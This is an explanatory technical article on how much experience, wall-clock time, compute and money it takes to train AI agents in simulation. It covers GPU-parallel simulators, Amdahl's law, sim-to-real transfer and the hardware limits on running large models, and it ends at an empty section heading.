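# Training capable AI agents in simulation: how much time and compute it takes

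## What has to be counted when an agent is trained in a simulation?

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses an action, and training improves its choices. Much of that training happens in simulation, where a second program imitates part of the world, such as a robot's body and the floor under it, a video game or an office computer, and responds to the agent's actions. A simulated robot can fall without damaging anything, engineers can run thousands of copies of it at once, and some simulated worlds run much faster than the real one. The time that training takes is separate from the amount of computation it uses, a difference that the phrase "faster than real time" tends to obscure.

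### A robot learns to walk

Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that led to more reward become more likely. For example, *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that was trained to follow a joystick. At each moment the robot's software receives 45 numbers, including the angles and speeds of its joints, the direction of gravity and the velocity that the joystick commands. A policy, here a neural network, turns those numbers into 12 target angles, one per joint. The simulator then computes what the legs and the floor do next, and returns 45 new numbers and a reward. The reward is a single score that is higher when the robot moves as commanded and lower when it slips, falls or works its motors hard.

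That cycle is one environment step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

S_t → A_t → (R_{t+1}, S_{t+1}),

where S is the state of the world, A the action and R the reward. A run of steps from start to finish is an episode. For this robot an episode ends after 1,000 steps or at the first fall, and then the robot starts afresh. (Some tasks, such as cooling a data centre, have no natural end.)

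The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, because a step that scores well now may tip the robot over a moment later. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory tutorial, gives the two common ways to total the reward. One is a plain sum over the episode. The other multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. In walking tasks, rewards can lose most of their weight within seconds. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) sets γ to 0.97 for a robot that acts 50 times a second, so a reward two seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value.

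At first the policy makes the robot flail. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, then the cycle repeats. Naik and colleagues ran 8,192 copies of the robot at once, for 250 million steps in all, on one consumer graphics card. This took about 11 minutes, including 3 to compile the code. They then loaded the policy onto a physical robot, which walked over concrete, pebbles, grass and sand without falling.

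### Experience, wall-clock time, compute and money

How long did that robot practise? There are at least two honest answers, eight minutes and about two months.

The eight minutes are wall-clock time, the real time that passed during training. The two months are experience, the simulated time added up across all copies. Experience is the number of steps multiplied by the length of a step. Naik and colleagues built on *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), whose walking policies act 50 times a second on real robots. If the same rate holds here, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, and 250 million steps make 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

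Compute is the arithmetic the chips perform, and money is what someone pays for the chips. The four quantities can change separately. Splitting a run perfectly across two identical chips halves the wall-clock time but leaves compute and cost unchanged. A learning algorithm that makes more updates per step may need less experience and more compute. A rise in rental prices changes only the cost.

Experience and wall-clock time are tied together by an identity:

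experience = number of copies × speed per copy × wall-clock time.

Speed per copy is the number of simulated seconds that pass in one copy per real second, so a value of 1 is real time. Run 1,000 copies at real time for 30 days and the agent gathers 30,000 days of experience, which is about 82 years. A single copy would have to run at 1,000 times real time to gather as much in the same month. (The speed here is an average over the whole run. In many set-ups the simulated worlds stand still while the network updates, and those pauses pull the average down.)

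Dividing the total speed by the number of copies gives the speed of each copy, which the phrase "faster than real time" hides. In the walking example, 5 million simulated seconds in about 480 real ones is a total speed of roughly 10,000 times real time. With 8,192 copies, each ran at about 1.3 times real time, and none simulated much more than ten minutes. The salamander's training used 8,192 copies and 300 million steps at 50 steps per simulated second. That is 69 days of experience, and it took about an hour and a half on one graphics card. The total speed was about 1,100 times real time, but each copy ran at only about a seventh of real time.

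A claim of "1,000 times faster than real time" may describe one very fast simulation or thousands of slow ones. The difference hardly matters for a robot whose episodes last 20 seconds, but it matters a great deal for a task that takes six months, because simulations running at ordinary speed need six months to finish their first episode, however many run at once.

### What the simulator is for

Which of these quantities to watch most closely depends on the simulator's job. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* separates two jobs that researchers often conflate. One is to serve as a "digital twin", a simulation close enough to reality that engineers can train a policy in it and then use that policy in the real world. The walking robot's simulator is an example. The robot's makers gave the simulated copies slightly different masses, limb lengths and friction so that the policy would cope with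 a real body that matched none of them exactly.

A "vibe simulator" is a test bed for algorithms that takes few resources and captures the rough dynamics of the real system. Its users discard the policy they train in it but keep the training procedure, which they then run on data from the real system. In the essay's example, a wireless networks project, one collaborator had in mind a faithful model of how radio beams reflect (perhaps an insurmountable research project of its own), while the other wanted a crude simulator for finding bugs.

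The distinction between a stand-in and a test bed settles some arguments about fair counting. The Go-Explore algorithm solved the notoriously hard video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by repeatedly resetting the game to situations it had already reached, and critics asked whether that was cheating. Resets are legitimate in a stand-in, because the learning really happens in the simulator, but they are invalid in a test bed for a system that nobody can rewind. An extra year of experience in a stand-in requires only the compute to generate it, whereas every simulated hour in a test bed represents an hour that the real system will one day have to supply. A method that uses little compute but too much experience therefore fails in a test bed.

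### Where the compute goes

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. In a training run the work has three parts: running the world, running the policy, and updating the policy. For N environment steps,

compute ≈ N × (w + p + u),

where w is the work of advancing the world by one step, p the work of choosing one action and u the updating work per step. The formula flatters w a little. A game's rules consist largely of branching and memory look-ups, which FLOP measure badly, so people often count that part in processor time instead.

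The other two terms can be estimated from the size of the network. One pass through a simple network takes about 2 FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A training pass takes about three times as much computation, because it also has to run backwards through the network to work out how to change each weight. The salamander's training goes over each batch four times, so its u is roughly 12p.

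For a small network, p is tiny. Zakka and colleagues use policies with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units for their walking robots. With 45 inputs and 12 outputs, such a network has about 190,000 weights and needs about 400,000 FLOP per action. The walking robot's 250 million actions would together take about 10^14 FLOP, which a current data-centre chip could in principle perform in a tenth of a second.

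The time goes mostly to simulating the world. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) timed each part of an environment step and found that the physics simulation took longest, while the time for running the policy barely changed as the number of robots grew. In *RL-Scope*, Gleeson, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) surveyed a range of algorithms and simulators and found that simulation took between 38% and 74% of the running time. A rich game with detailed physics, graphics and many characters raises w further without changing p, so training a small network in such a game mostly means spending time running the game.

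Once the simulator is fast enough, updating the networks can take longer than running the simulation. Zakka and colleagues trained two policies from camera images, with physics and rendering on the graphics chip (GPU). Physics, rendering and running the policy together took 9% of training time for balancing a pole and 43% for a robot arm that picks up a cube. Most of the remaining time was spent updating the networks that process the images.

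With a large language model as the policy, the proportions reverse. The model needs a full pass through the network for each token (word fragment) it produces. If it uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 500 tokens before it acts, that single action takes about 10^14 FLOP, as much as all 250 million actions of the walking robot. If the world is a text file or a simple web page, w is negligible by comparison. *Optimzing our LLM RL Pipeline*, an engineer's account of building such a training system, reports that the environment used to be the usual bottleneck in gathering experience, but that with language models it tends to be the network.

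In some cases, the simulation and the agent each take a large share of the training time. *WM-R1* (2026) trains an agent to operate a phone simulated by a neural network with 8 billion parameters, which writes the code for the next screen for a browser to draw. The simulated phone takes about 45% of the time, the agent's reasoning and actions 35%, and the training updates 20%. The simulation's share depends on how much computation it needs relative to the agent's policy, and a simulation that runs on a large neural network needs a lot.

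### From GPU-hours to FLOP and dollars

Laboratories rent or budget for chips by the GPU-hour, one chip for one hour. The conversion is

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation.

Nvidia's H100, the common reference chip, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that most training uses. The newer B200 has a peak a little over twice as high. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak that a training run achieves. Well-tuned training of a large network reaches about 40%, so an H100 delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour in such a run.

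Reinforcement learning often leaves more of a chip's capacity unused. A language model generates text one token per sequence at a time, so the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. With small networks, the chip is often idle instead. In the workloads that Gleeson and colleagues profiled, running and updating the network were supposed to use the GPU heavily, but they kept it busy for at most 12.9% of their duration, and common monitoring tools greatly overstated its use. GPU-hours are therefore a poor measure of the arithmetic done, though they reliably measure what someone rented.

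GPU rental prices have changed a lot in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March, up from $1.70 in October 2025. By August, the market rate for an H100 was approaching $3, according to Silicon Data figures reported in the Russian news article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 on demand since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The last column below converts these prices at 40% utilisation; at 10%, every figure would be four times as high.

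| Chip and terms | Source | Price per GPU-hour | Price of 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | about $1,600 |
| H100, market rate, August 2026 | *Какая амортизация GPU?* | near $3 | about $2,100 |
| H100, Nebius on demand, October 2026 | Asianet Newsable | $4.50 | about $3,100 |
| B200, market rate, August 2026 | *Какая амортизация GPU?* | $5.50–5.80 | about $1,700–1,800 |
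| B200, Nebius on demand, October 2026 | Asianet Newsable | $8.50 | about $2,600 |

The same chip can thus cost nearly twice as much under one arrangement as under another. S&P Global Energy, which is starting daily price assessments for GPU rental, attributes the differences to chip generation, provider, type of service and contract. The price trend is also uncertain. Silicon Data's August figures show the B200's price up by less than a fifth since January, whereas a later Ornn Data reading, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, shows it up by 120%. Any dollar figure for a training run therefore needs a date, while figures in FLOP or GPU-hours stay useful for longer.

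Developers training agents to use software tools also pay to rent computers during time that produces no learning. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes tool delays, time spent checking results, and failed attempts among the sources of cost. If a fraction f of attempts fails, each usable one costs 1/(1−f) times as much, so a failure rate of one in five raises the cost by a quarter. Developers also rarely train just once. Zakka and colleagues point out that a first reward rule often produces odd behaviour, so someone has to rewrite the rule and train again.

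### When each copy runs at real time

Many environments cannot run much faster than real time. Developers training an agent on a live website usually can't speed up the site's responses, and a large model may take several seconds to choose a single click. With speed per copy fixed at 1, the identity reduces to wall-clock time = experience ÷ copies, and the total cost is the hours of experience times the hourly cost of running one copy and its agent.

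The 82 years from the earlier example are 720,000 copy-hours. If each copy needs one virtual processor core, at the $0.015 an hour that Nebius now charges, the month costs about $11,000. If each copy keeps a whole H100 busy at $4.50 an hour, it costs $3.2 million. Both runs gather the same experience in the same 30 days, and we can't tell from either cost whether 82 years is far too much practice for the skill or not nearly enough.

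## How fast can a simulated world run?

A simulator advances its world in small time steps. If each step covers 0.01 seconds and takes the computer one millisecond to calculate, the simulation runs at ten times real time. Engineers can speed this up by lengthening the steps or calculating each one faster. Longer steps soon cause errors. For example, the force on a foot striking the floor can rise from zero to its full value within a few milliseconds, and a simulator that skips the moment of impact may leave the foot below the floor. Faster calculation is also limited, because each step starts from the result of the one before, so a second chip can't begin the next step early.

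Neither limit applies to running more copies, since the copies don't depend on each other. Most recent speed-ups have therefore increased the total speed across copies, and they come from moving the simulated world onto a graphics chip.

### Thousands of worlds in one set of arrays

An ordinary processor (CPU) has perhaps a few dozen cores, and each core works quickly through its own list of instructions. A GPU has thousands of slower arithmetic units, and large groups of them carry out the same instruction at the same moment on different numbers. A GPU simulator therefore doesn't run 4,096 robots as 4,096 programs. It keeps one long array with the height of every robot, another with every robot's left knee angle, and so on. An environment step then goes like this:

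1. The policy takes in the observations of all 4,096 robots as one large table and returns a table of actions, with a row for each robot.
2. The simulator converts the actions into motor forces, finds the places where bodies touch and works out the contact forces, for all the robots together.
3. From the forces it gets every acceleration, and then updates the arrays: new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × time step, and new position = old position + new velocity × time step.
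4. It repeats the physics a few times if the agent acts less often than the physics advances.
5. It calculates the rewards and restarts any robot that has fallen.
6. The training algorithm picks up the results from the GPU's own memory and updates the policy there.

The CPU does little except queue the instructions. In older set-ups, at every step, it ran the physics itself, sent observations to the GPU and waited for actions to come back.

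A GPU runs many copies of a simulated world less efficiently when the copies need different amounts of work. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) describes in detail how to handle this in a video-streaming simulator, where the agent picks the picture quality of each few-second piece of video before it downloads. The simulator's CPU version steps through a recording of network speeds, interval by interval, until the piece has arrived. A large piece on a bad connection may take many intervals, while a small one may take only one. On a GPU, the arithmetic units simulating short downloads would sit idle until the longest download finished.

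So they removed the walk. For each recording they calculate in advance a running total Φ(t), the number of bytes that the network could have delivered by time t. A piece of d bytes requested at time τ then finishes at

Φ⁻¹(Φ(τ) + d),

which the simulator finds by looking up one number in a sorted list. The search halves the list the same number of times in every copy, so all the copies stay in step. Where an ordinary program would branch ("if the episode has ended, start a new one"), the GPU version starts a new episode in every copy and then throws the result away wherever the old episode was still going. That wastes arithmetic, which a GPU has in abundance. Only one small check per step, whether any episode has ended, goes back to the CPU.

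Few researchers write all this from scratch. Nvidia's Isaac Lab is a toolkit for training robots on top of the company's own simulator. MuJoCo, a free physics engine, has two GPU versions: MJX, which uses the programming library JAX, and MuJoCo Warp, which uses Nvidia's Warp. *SmallSatSim* (Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these systems and reports that Isaac Lab has the broader set of simulated sensors and graphics. It also notes that Isaac Lab now supports a newer engine, Newton, which does its physics there mainly through MuJoCo Warp, so Isaac Lab and MuJoCo are starting to share physics code. Brax is Google's physics engine in JAX, and Madrona runs many copies of simple game worlds on a GPU. PufferLib instead gets its speed from small games written in C for ordinary processor cores. The speed of each system depends on the robot, the cameras, the number of contacts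 and the length of a step, so measurements of particular worlds are more useful than a single figure for the whole system.

### Spacecraft and aircraft

Schwartz and colleagues simulate a small spacecraft manoeuvring near a space station. The fastest version of their simulator leaves out contact, so each step computes little more than the motion of a rigid body pushed by thrusters. On one A100, an older data-centre GPU, a single copy ran at 225 times real time. With 4,096 copies, each copy slowed to 134 times real time, but the total speed rose to about 547,000 times real time, roughly 2,430 times the speed of the single copy.

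The 547,000 is no help to an agent that needs one long, unbroken episode. At 134 times real time a simulated day takes about 11 minutes, and a six-month mission takes 33 hours to simulate once, with one copy or with all 4,096 finishing together. (Running a single copy by itself would cut this to about 20 hours.)

In *FALCON-S*, El Hariry, Lima and colleagues (2026) ran many more copies at once. They simulated aircraft flying close to the ground, with optional wind, sensor faults and sluggish engines. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, they measured 19.5 million environment steps a second with 16,384 copies and a peak of 73.6 million with 262,144. If each step covers the simulator's 10-millisecond time step, the peak is about 736,000 times real time in total, but only 2.8 times for each copy. With more than a million copies, the total fell slightly and each copy ran slower than real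 time.

Simulation speed depends on the software as well as the chip. El Hariry and colleagues also wrote the same physics in PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, and the Warp version ran 7.5 times as fast on the same GPU. A likely reason is that Warp can compile a whole physics step into a few GPU programs, whereas PyTorch typically launches a separate program for almost every operation, and each launch takes time.

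He and Liu measured that overhead. Their streaming simulator takes about 3.4 milliseconds per step on the GPU whether it runs one copy or 65,536, because it spends nearly all of that time launching the same fixed series of small calculations. A single CPU core takes about 6 microseconds to run a step for one copy. Each step covers about four seconds of viewing, so one copy runs at about 700,000 times real time on the CPU core and about 1,200 times on the GPU. The GPU needs about a thousand copies to match the total speed of that one core, and about 16,000 to match a 24-core processor using all its cores. With 262,144 copies, it reaches 287 times the speed of the single core.

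A GPU is therefore the wrong machine for running one simple world as fast as possible. It suits tasks with short episodes, where only the total speed across all worlds matters.

### A robot in a house

Simulated worlds with many objects and realistic images are among the slowest to run. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest that uses a simulator built on Nvidia's Isaac Sim, a simulated two-armed robot does household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that placed ninth. The team tested its policies by running six simulators at once on a single RTX PRO 6000, a large workstation GPU. The six simulators together ran 33 steps a second. A second of simulated time takes 30 steps, so their combined speed was about 1.1 times real time, but each simulator ran only about 5.5 steps a second,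 less than a fifth of real time.

| Simulated world | Copies | Total speed (× real time) | Speed per copy (× real time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, no contact, A100 (Schwartz and colleagues) | 1 | 225 | 225 |
| Same | 4,096 | 547,000 | 134 |
| Aircraft, CPU (El Hariry and colleagues) | 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Aircraft, RTX 4090 | 16,384 | 195,000 | 12 |
| Same | 262,144 | 736,000 | 2.8 |
| Same | 1,048,576 | 671,000 | 0.64 |
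| House and robot, RTX PRO 6000 (Larchenko and colleagues) | 6 | 1.11 | 0.18 |

The aircraft rows again assume 10 milliseconds a step, and the household row comes from testing finished policies, without any network updates. Even without those updates, one GPU running six houses would need 52 days to gather 58 days of experience, which the four-legged robot from the first section gathered in eight minutes. Larchenko and colleagues paid about $300 for a full evaluation of 1,000 episodes, which took 20 hours on eight machines. At their average speed over such an evaluation, that is a little over $2 per simulated hour, or about $3,000 for 58 simulated days.

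Some of the difference comes from rendering images for the robot's three cameras. When the team rendered at the low resolution that their policy uses, the running time fell by 15% and the memory for each simulator dropped from 14–15 gigabytes to about 3. Memory limits how many copies fit on a chip. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so a million simulated aircraft can use at most about 24 kilobytes each. The simulated house takes more than 100,000 times as much, even at the lower resolution.

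Simulating contact also takes a lot of compute. With n objects, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs that might be touching. Simulators can rule out most of them quickly, but they have to solve for the remaining contact forces jointly, since pressing on the top plate of a stack changes the force under every plate below. The number of contacts also differs between copies of the world and from moment to moment, which makes a GPU less efficient because it relies on performing the same operations on many copies at once.

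A simulator also has to apply the rules of its world. In the household simulator, a robot can slice a fruit, which creates new objects, and the program has to track which appliances are on and which goals the robot has met. This code is mostly branches and bookkeeping. Larchenko and colleagues found that the CPU limited the speed, and that most of the gains came from using it more efficiently. Limiting the number of threads that each simulator starts and switching off unneeded screen updates cut the time for a set of 20 test episodes from 58 minutes to 34. Restoring a saved scene took about 10 seconds, compared with 7.6 minutes for restarting the simulator. The contest's official software for running several copies wasted 45–48% of its steps because finished copies waited for the slowest one, so the team refilled each slot as soon as it became free.

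Some worlds can't move to a GPU because only the company that makes them can rewrite them. X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, has a closed flight model. QPlane, a research tool that connects agents to X-Plane, can't run many copies efficiently, according to El Hariry and colleagues. Outsiders also can't rewrite most commercial games, or the websites and office programs on which developers train language-model agents. The remaining options are to rent more computers, write a simpler imitation by hand or train a neural network to imitate the original.

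### What a faster simulator can save

A faster simulator shortens only the part of training spent on simulation. That part is often most of the training time, but the rest still takes as long as before, so a simulator 100 times as fast will not cut training from a day to about a quarter of an hour. The actual saving can be calculated with Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about parallel computers.

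Suppose simulation takes a fraction f of the training time, and a new simulator does the same work s times as fast. The rest of the training, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The new training time is (1 − f) + f/s of the old one, so training speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

However large the simulator's speedup s becomes, the overall training speedup S can't exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the original training time spent on simulation. If simulation takes half the training time, even an infinitely fast simulator would only double the speed of training.

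He and Liu's measurements fit the formula closely. With 4,096 copies and one CPU process running the simulated world, simulation took 87.4% of the training time, so faster simulation alone could speed up training at most 1/0.126, or about eight, times. Their GPU simulator ran about nine times as fast. By the formula, that should speed up training 4.5 times, and they measured 4.53. Simulation then took 44.5% of the training time, so even a simulator that took no time would less than double the new training speed.

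With 64 copies, moving the simulation from the CPU to the GPU slowed training to 0.40 times its former speed. The GPU's launch overhead was spread over so few copies that each simulated step took more than six times as long as on the CPU. Simulation had taken only 23% of the time, so even an instantaneous simulator would have made training at most 1.3 times as fast. The two versions were equally fast somewhere between 256 and 1,024 copies.

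Steps per second are only a means to a good policy, so He and Liu also timed how long training took to reach a given quality of video. With 4,096 copies the GPU version got there in 2 minutes and the CPU version in 7.5. But the CPU version with only 256 copies needed just 2.25 minutes, because with fewer copies the network gets an update after less experience. One could truthfully advertise this simulator as 287 times as fast as a CPU core, 4.5 times as fast in training, or about 12% quicker at producing a good policy than a well-chosen CPU set-up. (For testing finished policies, where there are no updates to wait for, the team puts the gain at 415 times.)

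In several of the fast worlds, simulation takes almost none of the training time. El Hariry and colleagues trained an aircraft to hold its altitude with 150 million steps in under five minutes. At the speed they measured for 16,384 copies, simulation accounts for about eight seconds of that. They put its share at under 10% of training time, so even an infinitely fast simulator would speed up training by 11% at most. Simulation took 38% to 74% of the time for the older algorithms that Gleeson and colleagues surveyed, so an infinitely fast simulator would make training 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast.

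The formula assumes that simulation and network updates alternate. If they run at the same time on separate chips, the slower one limits the overall speed, and speeding up the other doesn't help.

Once experience is plentiful, further reductions in training time and compute have to come from the learning algorithm. In *WarpSAC*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-examined safeguards designed for scarce data. One safeguard trains two networks to estimate future reward and uses the lower estimate, so that the agent does not overestimate the reward from situations it has rarely met. With thousands of simulated copies, the agent meets most situations often, and on GPU-simulated tasks the team could drop the second network and a constraint on the size of the weights. They trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and had it running on the real robot in 35 minutes using one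 A800 data-centre GPU, compared with 55 minutes for the algorithm they started from.

In the household contest, the agent could slow down a run. Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, to control the robot in 14 difficult tasks, and the simulation paused while the model chose its next action. A typical episode took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events in it. Much of that time would remain even if the simulation ran a hundred times as fast.

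### How rough can the simulation be?

All the fast simulators leave something out. The fast version of the spacecraft simulator doesn't model contact. The aircraft simulator uses coefficients that El Hariry and colleagues worked out beforehand from the aircraft's shape, plus a short formula for the extra lift near the ground, instead of calculating airflow. Such a shortcut need not reduce accuracy much. When the controls were left alone and the aircraft was either high enough or simulated without the near-ground formula, its flights correlated at better than 0.98 with those of JSBSim, an established flight simulator, though the two simulators could both be wrong about the real aircraft.

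Engineers usually protect against a simulator's errors by varying the physics from copy to copy, as the makers of the four-legged robot did. With this method, called domain randomisation, they don't need to know the true physical values, as long as those values fall within or near the range they try.

Naik and colleagues tested how much this helps on their four-legged robot. They trained one policy with varied masses and limb lengths but constant friction, and a second with varied friction too. When the robot walked forward over wet vinyl, it fell in three of ten trials with the first policy and in none with the second, a difference that could be luck. A test on the side of a slope gave a clearer result. The robot fell nine times out of ten with a policy trained without any randomisation, but with one trained on simulated slopes it either crossed or stopped partway. On flat ground the unrandomised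 policy did about as well as the others, so randomisation mattered where the real ground differed from the simulated ground.

Humanoid robots are a harder test because they have more joints to control and fall over more easily. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two of them, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090. The simulated robots walked on flat and rough ground while the simulator shoved them every 5 to 10 seconds, delayed their actions and varied their mass, friction and motor response. In a harsher version, the shoves came every 1 to 3 seconds. The team then ran the policies on real robots of both types. For longer movements, they used four data-centre GPUs and 16,384 simulated copies, and a real G1 completed a dance of more than two minutes. The real-robot results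 are filmed demonstrations, which are weaker evidence than counted trials but would be hard to produce with a policy that doesn't work.

Randomisation increases the experience a policy needs, because it must learn to handle many kinds of ground and body. Seo and colleagues write that it had pushed humanoid training back up to several hours, even in fast simulators. Rough ground also slowed their simulation so much that it often became the bottleneck, so they reused stored experience for more network updates. Naik and colleagues needed 350 million steps for the slope policy, against 250 million for flat ground. Making up for a fast simulator's inaccuracy therefore takes back some of the time it saves, but for walking robots the trade-off has clearly been worthwhile.

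Skills learned in simulation don't always work on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, Spraggett (2023) trained a 50-centimetre humanoid to walk, kick and jump in Isaac Gym, the forerunner of Isaac Lab, with randomised settings. The skills worked in simulation but failed to transfer to the real robot. This is one student's thesis about a 3D-printed robot, so it doesn't show how often transfer fails. The published successes don't show this either, because researchers seldom write papers about policies that failed.

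Randomisation can only vary what the simulator contains. Naik and colleagues give tasks with non-rigid objects as an example of what can't yet be simulated well, and varying the friction won't teach a robot to fold a shirt if the simulator has no cloth. It also matters which details engineers leave out. Larchenko and colleagues found that the low-resolution pictures made no measurable difference, with the robot succeeding in 28 of 50 episodes at one resolution and 30 at the other. But when GPT-6 Astra practised with a lighter robot base and different cameras, what it learned didn't carry over to the official settings, even though both versions ran in the same simulator. Handling objects seems to need a more accurate simulation than walking does, and it is also what simulators currently run most slowly.

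The blog essay *Reinforcement learning, deterministic chaos, and scaling simulation* makes a more general case for realism. Many physical systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. If a simulator starts with an error ε that grows as ε·e^(λt), it stays within a tolerance Δ of reality until

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends that time by the same amount. The essay concludes that the compute needed to train agents for the real world will grow exponentially with precision, and that developers should use that much.

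The argument is strong for forecasting the weather a month ahead, but much weaker for a walking robot, which doesn't have to predict where its feet will be a minute from now. The robot measures its joints and tilt 50 times a second and corrects itself, so errors in the simulator have only a fraction of a second to grow before new measurements arrive. The policy has to respond sensibly to whatever state the robot is in, and it learns to do this by training in many slightly wrong worlds.

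The essay retells a second-hand story about DeepMind researchers whose trained policy became nearly useless on a real robot because the simulator left out slight wear in the robot's parts. More precise arithmetic wouldn't have fixed this omission. Engineers usually discover such omissions by running the policy on the robot and watching it fail, then correct the simulator and train again. Seo and colleagues give this cycle as their main reason for wanting fast training. When a training run takes 15 minutes, a team can repeat the cycle several times a day.

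## Can many copies at ordinary speed replace one fast copy?

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight over a map. The program had learned by playing against itself, and for most of that practice the games ran at about half of real time. OpenAI's engineers chose the slow speed because it let them run slightly more than twice as many games on the same machines, which raised the combined speed of all the games (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

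Replacing one fast game with two slow ones makes sense only if the policy learns as much from an hour of play in each slow game as from two hours in the fast one. It often does, but the exceptions depend on how much experience a single update can use and how long it takes for the agent to get feedback on whether it did well.

### One policy in thousands of games

The games ran on ordinary processors. At every step (0.133 seconds of play), each game sent its heroes' observations to a pool of GPUs, which ran the policy for about 60 requests at a time and sent back the actions. Up to 1,536 other GPUs trained the network. Each computed a gradient from 120 fragments of play, all 16 steps long. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, which gives the direction to change that weight to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The system averaged the gradients, and every training GPU applied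 the same change to its own copy of the network.

One such update used 120 × 16 × 1,536 steps, or 2.9 million, equal to about four and a half days of play. After every 32 updates, roughly once a minute, the learning machines published new weights, and games in progress switched to them.

All of the copies' long-term knowledge is in the weights they share, so nobody has to merge the copies afterwards. They differ only in what they currently observe and in a short-term memory of a few thousand numbers that the network carries from step to step. The five heroes on a team are also five copies of one network. If one copy discovers a good ambush, a minute or two later every other copy becomes very slightly more likely to try it.

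### Why a large model is hard to speed up

OpenAI Five had about 159 million weights, which is small by current standards. With a much larger network, one copy can't run very fast, because the network takes too long to choose its actions, however fast the simulated world runs.

A chip's arithmetic units have room beside them for only a small part of a large network. The rest of the weights sit in the chip's main memory, and every forward pass has to bring in all the active ones, meaning those that the network uses for the current token. This gives a simple upper limit:

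passes per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights.

An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so eight of them read about 27. If the active weights take up one terabyte, the eight chips can make at most 27 passes a second. At one token per pass, an agent that writes 500 tokens before each action needs at least 18 seconds to act.

The example slightly understates the hardware needed. Eight H100s hold only 640 gigabytes, and the network would need at least 13 chips. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory, so a group of H100s filled with active weights can make at most about 42 passes a second, however large the network and however many chips hold it.

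Running more copies takes far less hardware than running one copy faster. Once the chip has read a weight from memory, it can use that weight for many copies before reading the next one. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, and each copy does two FLOP with it, so about 300 copies can share each read before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The same eight chips that produce 27 tokens a second for one copy could in principle produce about 8,000 a second in total for 300 copies, with each copy running almost as fast.

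Real systems gain less, partly because each copy needs its own record of the text so far, called the KV cache, which the chip must also read at every pass. *Optimzing our LLM RL Pipeline* calculates that 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens needed 7.5 gigabytes of cache, for a model whose full weights took about 9 gigabytes. After fixes to the program's memory use, going from 32 to 128 sequences per chip multiplied total speed by about 2.5, so each sequence took about 1.6 times as long.

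Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the same effect at Tencent while training language models. On fixed hardware, collecting 256 responses took 39 seconds and collecting 1,024 took 68 seconds, so four times the experience took 1.74 times as long. With another model and training method, quadrupling the batch raised the rate of collection to only 1.36 times its previous level, and nearly all of that gain came from the first doubling. But doubling the batch roughly doubled the time updates took, because an update already processes many tokens in parallel and leaves little capacity idle.

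Jacob Cannell, who writes about the hardware needs of brain-like AI, estimates that a network the size of a human brain needs about 1,000 GPUs to hold and run even one copy at roughly the speed of human thought. The same GPUs can run about 1,000 copies at that speed, and a million GPUs can run a million copies, still at ordinary speed. The hardware needed for a single mind on such chips is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by its speed, and only running more copies reduces the hardware needed per mind. Cannell doesn't think this slows training down much. In his view, 1,000 copies are almost as good as a 1,000-fold speed-up, and either would accumulate a human lifetime of experience in about a month.

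He is right about the discount, though engineers can gain some speed by using more chips. If the terabyte is spread over 80 H100s, each has a tenth as much to read, which raises the limit to about 270 passes a second. But the chips then have to exchange results within every layer of the network. If there are 100 layers with two exchanges each, and an exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges alone take 2 milliseconds per pass, so the network can't exceed 500 passes a second on any number of chips. A 1,000-fold speed-up over the original 27 passes a second would leave 37 microseconds for each pass, enough for only three exchanges. A small model can also draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which typically makes generation two or three times faster. Cannell expects that only chips that store weights and do arithmetic in the same place, as neurons do, could combine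 a brain's size with a much higher speed.

While a language model learns from existing text, a chip can process thousands of positions in one pass because all the words are already available. An agent has to act before it can see what happens next, so its steps have to run one after another.

### How much experience can one update use?

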